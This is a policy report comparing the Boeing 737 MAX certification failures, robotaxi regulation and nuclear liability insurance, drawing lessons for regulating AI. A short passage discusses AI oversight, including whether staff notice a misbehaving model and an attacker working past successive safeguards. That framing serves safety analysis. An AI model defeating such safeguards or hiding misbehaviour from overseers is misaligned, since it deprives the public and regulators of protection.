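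Boeing rated the most serious false activation as hazardous, not catastrophic, so it had to show a rate below one in ten million flight hours. It reached that figure partly by assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight range at the time, which allowed the system itself to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this a non-standard use of a figure meant for choosing flight tests. Both aircraft crashed during ordinary climbs after take-off, where the 1-in-1,000 figure did not apply.

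The rating also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, one to notice the fault and three to act. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move just over one degree, which a pilot could easily overcome. Boeing took the four seconds from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no study to support the number, and in a NASA experiment, working airline pilots had taken much longer to respond, even to faults they expected.

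Boeing had contrary evidence from a simulator session in November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. The stabiliser could move more than twice as far in ten seconds as in four. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger an activation.

The four-second assumption had some basis, because Boeing and the FAA expected a faulty MCAS to look like a runaway stabiliser, an emergency that pilots train for and can stop with two switches. But MCAS could start again after a pilot had corrected it. When a Boeing engineer asked in 2016 whether this was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he did not think so, but that a pilot fighting the software could end up badly out of trim.

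### What the FAA was told

In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the removal did not know about the redesign, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

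Courthouse News reported that FAA flight-test staff knew of the changes, while certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements told investigators that they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the description of MCAS was scattered across so many documents that its importance was hard to recognise. The review's members believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

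The delegated employees were supposed to prevent such gaps. At least four knew of the ten-second result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that it had no duty to share the documents, and the committee accepted that not every such failure to report broke a rule. Another delegate asked in 2015 whether one faulty sensor could make MCAS act wrongly. Concerns that a delegate raised about faulty readings after a 2016 test flight also stayed inside the company. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of the delegates who answered perceived "undue pressure".

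Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the promise could cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Avoiding simulator training became a design objective. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. He told the committee that when he approved the stronger MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

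### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, on a Lion Air MAX flying to Jakarta, a newly fitted sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the two switches. The captain's log did not mention the switches. The next day, on a flight with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

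The FAA then estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an emergency notice to airlines, it told pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser but left out the name MCAS, which had appeared in a draft. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months, according to NBC San Diego.

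### The fines and the grounding

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept certain promises. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In March 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged.

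In January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. In May the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department settled without a conviction, and in November O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request. He wrote that he disagreed with the department that dismissal served the public interest, but that he lacked the power to refuse.

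| Sanction | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine, 2021 | $243.6 million |
| Compensation to airlines, 2021 | $1.77 billion |
| Fund for victims' families, 2021 | $500 million |
| Civil penalty for misleading investors, 2022 | $200 million from Boeing and $1 million from its former chief executive |
| Further criminal fine, 2025 | $243.6 million |
| Further payment for victims' families, 2025 | $444.5 million |
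| Required spending on compliance, safety and quality, 2025 | $455 million |

The fines and civil penalty on Boeing come to about $690 million. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, over 25 times as much. The compensation to airlines partly overlaps with that estimate, since airlines left without aircraft were among the main claimants.

The first fine equalled what prosecutors said Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, so by Shavell's rule it could deter only if detection were certain. The $690 million would deter a calculating firm only if it thought the chance of paying was more than 35 per cent. The grounding cost enough to outweigh the same saving even if the chance of being grounded was only about 1 in 70.

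The prospect of a grounding did not deter Boeing either. The firm could afford to pay damages, and a crash was bound to attract attention. But its managers had not recognised the danger, and the chief engineer did not know the facts that would have revealed it, so they underestimated the risk, like the firms in Shavell's model.

Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that even while the MAX was grounded and the FAA was deciding whether to let it fly again, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA's power to keep the aircraft grounded was still effective, because Boeing could not deliver any until the agency approved the redesign.

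### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the safety review. It must also approve each delegated employee individually, and managers who interfere with these employees' work can face civil penalties. Large manufacturers must run formal safety management systems.

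These provisions closely address what went wrong. Under the new duty, Boeing could not lawfully have kept the single sensor and the larger stabiliser movement from the FAA. But a company that knowingly withholds such information owes at most $1 million per violation, the same as the discount Boeing promised Southwest on one aircraft. Unless the FAA counted many violations, the fine could not offset a saving of hundreds of millions. The FAA can also refuse the certificate, which gives the duty more force.

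Changing the FAA's own practice has taken longer. In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, made 14 recommendations and found it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious danger at Boeing. It lists two recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule on amended designs. A further review in 2023, reported by Airliner Watch (2023), found that the FAA still lacked measured data on human factors, which include the four-second assumption.

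### Delegation failed, or one case did

The House committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and the FAA's closeness to the company it regulated. Both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations. The committee argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system was flawed. It also found cases, some on other Boeing aircraft, in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

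The Department of Transportation Special Committee, five aviation and safety experts appointed by the transportation secretary, called delegation appropriate and effective and warned that dismantling the system could endanger a remarkable safety record. Deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. Experts the committee consulted doubted that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer.

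That comparison makes the system look better than it is. The starting point is unusually high because two crashes killed 340 people in the United States in 1996, and the 2019 figure excludes the MAX crashes because both airlines were foreign. The worldwide record is still very good, at about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years that the Joint Authorities Technical Review considered. Most of those aircraft passed through some form of delegated certification, which is strong evidence that delegation can work.

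The Special Committee's report is weaker evidence that the problem was a single lapse, because the committee described its approach as collaborative rather than investigatory and reported before the House investigation had finished. The inspector general agreed with the committee that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that is a reason to change the process. Delegation worked badly where the FAA had too few specialists to ask the right questions and relied on Boeing to point out what was new. The 2020 act is written to fix much of this, but airliners with serious design faults are too rare for the accident rate to show yet whether it has worked.

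### From aircraft to AI

Like Boeing, the developer of an AI model knows more about its product than any regulator does, and its testers usually work for the people who want to meet the release date. An outside auditor whom the developer chooses and pays, as under the Illinois law, is more independent than a Boeing delegate but still depends on the client. A duty to report specific facts, such as a failed test or a change that makes a system more powerful, relies less on the tester's courage. Rules for AI can also copy the requirement to check assumptions about people. If a safeguard depends on an employee noticing that a model is misbehaving, someone should measure how long ordinary employees take to notice when they are not expecting it.

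The one-in-a-billion target is much harder to copy. Aviation regulators derived it from decades of accidents, and engineers apply it to parts whose failure rates they have measured in service. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI. Multiplying failure probabilities together also works only if the failures are independent. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, and an attacker who defeats one safeguard may look for a way past the next. A figure of one in a billion for an AI system would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it, as Boeing's one in ten million did.

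Aviation also has agreed tests, flight recorders and public accident investigations, so regulators learned within days that the two crashes resembled each other. Harm from an AI system may leave no physical evidence, and its victims may not know which system was involved. There is also no equivalent of grounding for a model that people have already downloaded.

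## Robotaxis: the maker certifies, the regulator recalls

An American carmaker can sell a new model without the government first approving its safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes minimum standards for brakes, lights, seat belts and other equipment, and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them. NHTSA then tests a sample of cars, investigates crashes and complaints, and can order a recall, which requires the manufacturer to repair a fault free of charge. It can also fine a company for breaking a standard or concealing a defect, with a maximum of just under $140 million for a related series of violations.

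The system spares manufacturers the long wait that drug companies face, but a dangerous design can reach the public before any official has checked whether it is safe. The trade-off has probably been worthwhile for ordinary cars, because crashes are common enough for a defective part to show up in crash records.

### What the standards achieved

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, with benefits worth $17.3 trillion against costs of about $1 trillion. Most of that benefit is the dollar value the agency places on life and health. Avoided economic losses, such as medical bills, missed work and damaged property, account for $3.7 trillion.

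The agency was evaluating its own rules, but its researchers Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, attributed 63 per cent of the net benefit to the federal requirements and the rest to features that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. Carmakers may have fitted some of those features because they expected a rule. Even so, buyers will evidently pay for a good deal of protection for themselves.

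The economist Sam Peltzman, who also criticised the drug rules, argued in 1975 that drivers offset the benefit of safety standards by driving less carefully when they feel safer. He found that the early standards had not reduced total road deaths, partly because more pedestrians were dying. NHTSA's method cannot fully test this argument, since measuring how well a seat belt protects people in a crash doesn't show whether belted drivers crash more often. But a complete offset is hard to reconcile with the later fall in the death rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, records that deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and attributes much of the fall to better vehicle design.

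Feeling safe can't make software reckless, but other road users might change how they behave around it. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a member of the public who warned, in a comment on a NHTSA proposal, that drivers may cut in front of a driverless car because they expect it to give way.

### Rules written for cars with drivers

No federal standard tests how well a car drives, because driving used to be the job of a licensed human. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company and a sister company of Google, adds sensors and software to ordinary cars that already comply with the standards, so it could start a driverless service without federal permission. Amazon's Zoox built a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, and needed an exemption from eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers and rear visibility.

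NHTSA granted the Zoox exemption in July 2026. It covers up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years (Land Line, *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the agency can widen the conditions of operation as the technology matures, much as a drug trial exposes more people in each phase.

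Otherwise the agency has mostly been removing obstacles. During 2026 it proposed to drop requirements for brake pedals, turn-signal controls and other equipment in cars that no human can drive. Public comment on the lighting proposal closed on 26 November. In June it withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme for driverless vehicles proposed in January 2025 (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A three-year, $5 million consortium is to gather data for the first standards on driving performance, and NHTSA plans to ask the public how such tests should work. Until those standards exist, its main tools for regulating how these cars drive are recalls and a 2021 order that makes companies report crashes.

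### California's permits and the Cruise collision

Some states have filled the gap. In California a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test driverless cars and then to deploy them. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Cities have no veto, although San Diego's council voted in September 2026 to ask for one.

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

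Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

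Cruise later paid fines of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report, about $2.1 million in all. If hiding the dragging had kept the robotaxis on the road for another year, and that year had been worth $100 million to the company, these fines would not have deterred it even if discovery had been certain. Losing the permits was far more serious. Cruise never restored its driverless service, and in December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding its robotaxis.

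A regulator can suspend a permit only if it finds out what happened, and in this case the company held the best evidence. Robotaxis record their crashes in great detail, so if companies had to hand over the complete recording, regulators would rely much less on what employees choose to mention.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human drivers' 3.77. Their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95 per cent lower.

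Such comparisons depend on how the company counts human crashes. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, its reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The figures also count every crash, whoever caused it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, and found that 48 began when another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

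The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own check of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024. The resulting paper, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reported 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. IIHS could not check any other company this way because the federal order requires firms to report crashes but not miles. Adding mileage to the reports would cost little, and without it a regulator cannot tell whether a fleet has many crashes because it is dangerous or because it is large.

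The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets is therefore strong, but the human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

### 275 million miles

Deaths are much harder to assess than injuries because they are rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

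That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving it, and 11 billion to have an 80 per cent chance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the simplest version of the test, which assumes no injuries, needs only 3.9 million miles.

Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but not without a death. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving its cars, one in San Francisco in January 2025 and one in Arizona later that year. Neither appeared to be Waymo's fault, but the human rate also includes deaths where a driver involved was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to count them. With two deaths, the same test requires about 580 million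 miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so the record is encouraging but proves very little about fatal crashes. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately.

A fleet of thousands of cars can drive 275 million miles in under two years, which a test fleet of a hundred could not. But it drives those miles on public roads after release, so the public is again taking part in the trial. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone, and recommended simulations, limited pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence arrives. Older miles also become less relevant as the company changes its software, and Waymo's total combines many versions.

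### When every car has the same fault

The calculation assumes each mile is a separate trial. One human driver's mistake does not make other drivers repeat it, but robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake. In April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed down for a flooded road and then drove into the water. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and an estimated 100 per cent of them had the defect. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock.

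Suppose a fleet of robotaxis drives 200 million miles a year, over which human drivers would be involved in about two deaths. Suppose also that the robotaxis never kill anyone in normal traffic, but the company updates their software every week, and each update has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a fault that kills 500 people before anyone can stop the cars. The expected toll is 2.6 deaths a year (52 × 500 ÷ 10,000), so the fleet is deadlier than human drivers. Yet there is a 97 per cent chance that it will go five years, and a billion miles, without a death. By the usual calculation, that record would show that the fleet was less than a third as deadly as human drivers.

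Counting miles is a mistake when the risk comes from updates. Five years of weekly updates is only 260, and if none of them causes a disaster, the rule of three shows only that the chance of a disastrous update is below about 1 in 87. To learn more, the company would have to test each update against rare conditions in simulation or try it on a few cars first. A trial on a few cars limits the damage but catches only faults that appear quickly. A switch that stops every car would help in some emergencies and cause others, as the gridlock in San Francisco suggests.

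Identical software also makes repairs much easier. Owners of ordinary recalled cars have to take them to a garage, and many never do. Waymo owns its fleet, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported that every affected car had received an interim update on the day of the flood incident. A regulator could hardly want a faster recall, but the repair also has to work.

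### Repairs that did not hold

Some of Waymo's repairs have not worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 occasions in 2025 when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, at least five of them after a software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo filed a recall that December. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed, because most of the violations it was examining happened after it.

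Waymo's freeway problems followed the same course. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that at least 13 such incidents led to the June recall of 3,871 vehicles. Waymo resumed the rides in July. Eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, and three more incidents occurred on 9 November. None of the eleven caused a collision or an injury.

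On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. It cited three cars that entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic in San Francisco the next day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quoted the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One dealt with closed lanes and still had no final remedy. The other followed a crash in May and dealt with cars failing to keep obeying a police officer who was briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already completed the update for that recall.

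Waymo's 82 per cent figure does not address the DMV's concern, because the benchmark excludes freeways and an average over all streets barely reflects the danger to a construction crew. The ban could also lead to injuries. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are in town, some passengers who switch to human drivers will be hurt, but nobody has the data to say whether they are. The order is narrow, though, since it leaves the city service running, and it requires Waymo to show that its correction works before the cars return to freeways. By contrast, a recall allowed Waymo to return to freeways in July with a repair that failed.

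### Authorisation in the United Kingdom

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before anyone may use it on the road as self-driving. The Act calls for safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter test than the average that Waymo uses. A named company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself.

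The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold what the authorities need, and it lets the government fine them and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Cruise's conduct in 2023 is close to what those provisions describe. British officials will still face the mileage problem, because they will have to judge a new system on simulations, limited trials and the company's own account, and no amount of that evidence can establish how often the system will kill people. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

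## Nuclear power: compulsory insurance for accidents no firm could pay for

A serious reactor accident could cost more than most electricity companies own. When the American nuclear industry began in the 1950s, insurers would not cover that risk at a price the companies could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires owners of nuclear power stations to insure against harm to the public and help pay for one another's accidents. In return, the law limits how much they can owe. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, so new reactors can join it until the end of 2065.

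### Two layers and a ceiling

Each site must carry the largest liability policy that private insurers will sell, currently $500 million. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor.

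If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. They pay nothing towards this second layer until after an accident, and then pay in instalments of no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for Congress, gives the maximum sums for an accident at one reactor.

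| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors, at up to $158 million each | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent on the second | The same owners, at up to $7.9 million each | $750 million |
| Anything further | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | No set amount |

The three layers add up to about $16.3 billion, which is also the most that the industry can owe.

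The Act also channels all claims to the reactor's owner, so a company that supplied a faulty valve does not pay the victims. After a severe release of radiation, the owner gives up most of its legal defences. Victims don't have to work out which of many firms was at fault, and insurers can put all their capacity behind one policy. The drawback is that the valve maker no longer has to fear claims from the public.

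Courts disagree about whether a company that obeyed federal safety limits can still be liable. One federal appeals court lets victims sue under a state's own standard of care, and three others do not. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to settle the question (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees*, 2026).

The largest payout so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including legal costs. No accident has used up the first layer of insurance, so owners have never had to pay for another owner's accident.

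### What the ceiling does to care

Critics call the ceiling a subsidy because owners do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The limit for three reactors at one American site would be $47.8 billion, so Congress or the victims would have to cover the remaining $42 billion or so.

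The value of that protection depends on the probability of such an accident, which nobody knows. If the chance were 1 in 100,000 per site each year, the uncovered damage would average about $420,000 a year per site, well below the average site premium of $1.5 million. At 1 in 10,000, it would average $4.2 million, nearly three times the premium.

Below the ceiling, sharing the bill weakens deterrence even more. Suppose a reactor accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors pay $100 million per reactor, including the one that failed. If the owner at fault were worth $5 billion, it would lose everything under ordinary strict liability, and victims would receive half of what they were owed. Under the Act, victims are paid in full and the owner loses $100 million.

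Supporters of the Act emphasise the first half of that bargain. Victims have an assured source of money, at little cost so far to taxpayers, and the industry still regards the limits as a condition for building any new reactor. In a meltdown the owner also loses an expensive reactor and the income from it, which gives it a strong reason to prevent one, but less reason to pay for measures that protect only the neighbours once a meltdown has begun. For those measures, the public depends mainly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down.

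### Whether owners watched one another

Plant owners who might have to pay for one another's accidents have a reason to check on one another's safety. Congress added the shared layer of insurance in 1975, but Trout notes that owners created no effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what its inspectors find. It already insured the industry when Three Mile Island happened, though nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without it.

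After 1979 the plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that covers damage to the plants themselves, including cleanup costs. An owner must belong to the institute to buy a policy, and the inspection results affect the premium. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

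Trout suggests that the shared layer had little effect because owners would pay only after an accident, whereas the mutual charges premiums every year. A rough calculation supports this. If a reactor had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that used up the second layer, that risk would cost the owner of another reactor an average of about $16,600 a year, barely enough to pay for an engineer's visit. But the actual accident had also shown owners that one badly run plant could ruin the reputation of them all, and this may have mattered more than the premiums.

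A shared reputation can also give companies a reason for secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge in court. According to Trout, the companies settled abruptly after pressure from other plant owners.

### When insurers make an industry safer

Insurance can make firms less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers make an industry safer only if their inspections, policy terms and premiums more than offset this effect. Trout sets out the conditions under which they are likely to do so. Frontier AI meets the conditions about the danger and the customers, but fails most of those about the law and the insurers.

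Insurers can make firms more careful only if firms are taking too little care to begin with. Trout finds most of this lack of care where an AI disaster would hurt third parties. He blames competition and overconfidence more than the judgment-proof problem, which his earlier work treated as the main cause. Insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay themselves.

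Insurers also take more care with a few large customers than with thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. AI easily meets this condition, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

For insurance to reduce accidents, the possible losses must be too large for the insurer to learn by trial and error. When losses are small and frequent, it can sell cheap policies and adjust the price after seeing the claims. In the pollution studies that Trout reviews, insurance against minor, frequent pollution sometimes made matters worse, while insurance against catastrophic leaks reduced leaks. AI disasters would be large enough, but this only helps if insurers cover them. Existing policies almost always exclude acts of war, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure.

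Insurers must also be able to estimate the danger. They have coped reasonably well with nuclear accidents, which they knew they could not predict precisely, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic took them by surprise. Experts have at least identified the main catastrophes AI could cause, but the technology changes quickly, criminals change their methods, and there are few past losses to study. AI mostly fails this condition, although Trout doubts that any other institution would do better with dangers nobody has thought of.

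The law must make clear who pays for an accident. An insurer can reduce claims by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove, and Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damaging information. Price-Anderson leaves little room for that, because the plant's owner is liable and has given up most of its defences. In the United States, it is not clear who would pay for an AI disaster, because there is almost no case law.

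The insurer should specialise in the industry and ideally be a mutual, so that its customers share the savings when accidents fall. It also helps to have only one insurer, because an insurer that pays for safety research may lose its now safer customers to a cheaper rival. Under negligence, however, courts tend to judge a firm by the industry's usual practice, so a single insurer can limit claims by keeping that practice undemanding. Strict liability removes this incentive. Nuclear power has had a single specialised insurer for its compulsory liability cover, but frontier AI has nothing similar.

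### What insurers sold and excluded in 2025 and 2026

An ordinary liability policy may cover harm from a company's AI tools simply because its wording doesn't mention them. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is of this "silent" kind, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Insurers have been preparing to withdraw coverage for AI. In January 2026 optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard wording that many American insurers use. The broadest of them removes coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. State regulators have approved more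 than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI, according to the news site The Information, as cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, and few customers have lost cover so far. The insurer AIG told regulators it had no current plans to use its own. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned insurers that exclusions would be a step backwards and said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

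A few insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Armilla tests a model before insuring it and refuses to cover anything to do with medical diagnosis or mental health, as Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports. Such testing is close to the private inspection that Trout wants, but the policies are small and mainly protect businesses against mistakes. Some cover only a named model used for a specified task. Others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most modern AI.

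AI developers can buy very little insurance compared with what they might owe. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025, although sources disputed that figure, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Anthropic agreed that year to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, some of it from its own funds. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

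Insurers lack the records they need to price AI coverage. AI-related claims have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers also cannot easily see how a customer uses AI, so careless customers may pay the same as careful ones.

A greater difficulty is that many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and hardly ever more than $20 million. If one flaw in a shared model causes all the losses, it pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the remaining year. The average is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive that year. By contrast, a reactor accident in one state does not make reactors fail in others.

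### Making developers buy cover

Trout therefore doubts that insurance for AI catastrophes will appear unless governments require it, and thinks a badly drafted requirement would achieve little. If the law made thousands of companies carry $100 million of general AI cover, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could. The biggest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have no reason to challenge its decisions.

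He proposes a much narrower law. Only the few frontier developers would have to insure against named catastrophes, for $2 billion or more each, and insurance from a developer's own subsidiary would not count. Since nobody sells such cover, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. It would threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool, which would charge more, if the developers refused.

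After talking to insurers, Trout expects them to charge AI developers 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. The owner of a one-reactor site pays about 0.2 per cent. At the rate Trout expects, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

Trout's employer sells AI insurance, so it has a financial interest in compulsory cover, but the nuclear precedent partly answers the objection about missing data. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents in the 1950s either, and began to model them once the government had pushed them into the market. Their task was easier than insuring AI, though, because a reactor stays much the same for decades and an inspector can measure the wear on its pipes.

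### Paying for a rival's accident

Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes a version of the second nuclear layer for AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe that it could not fully pay for, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. The proposal borrows the idea from state funds that make surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

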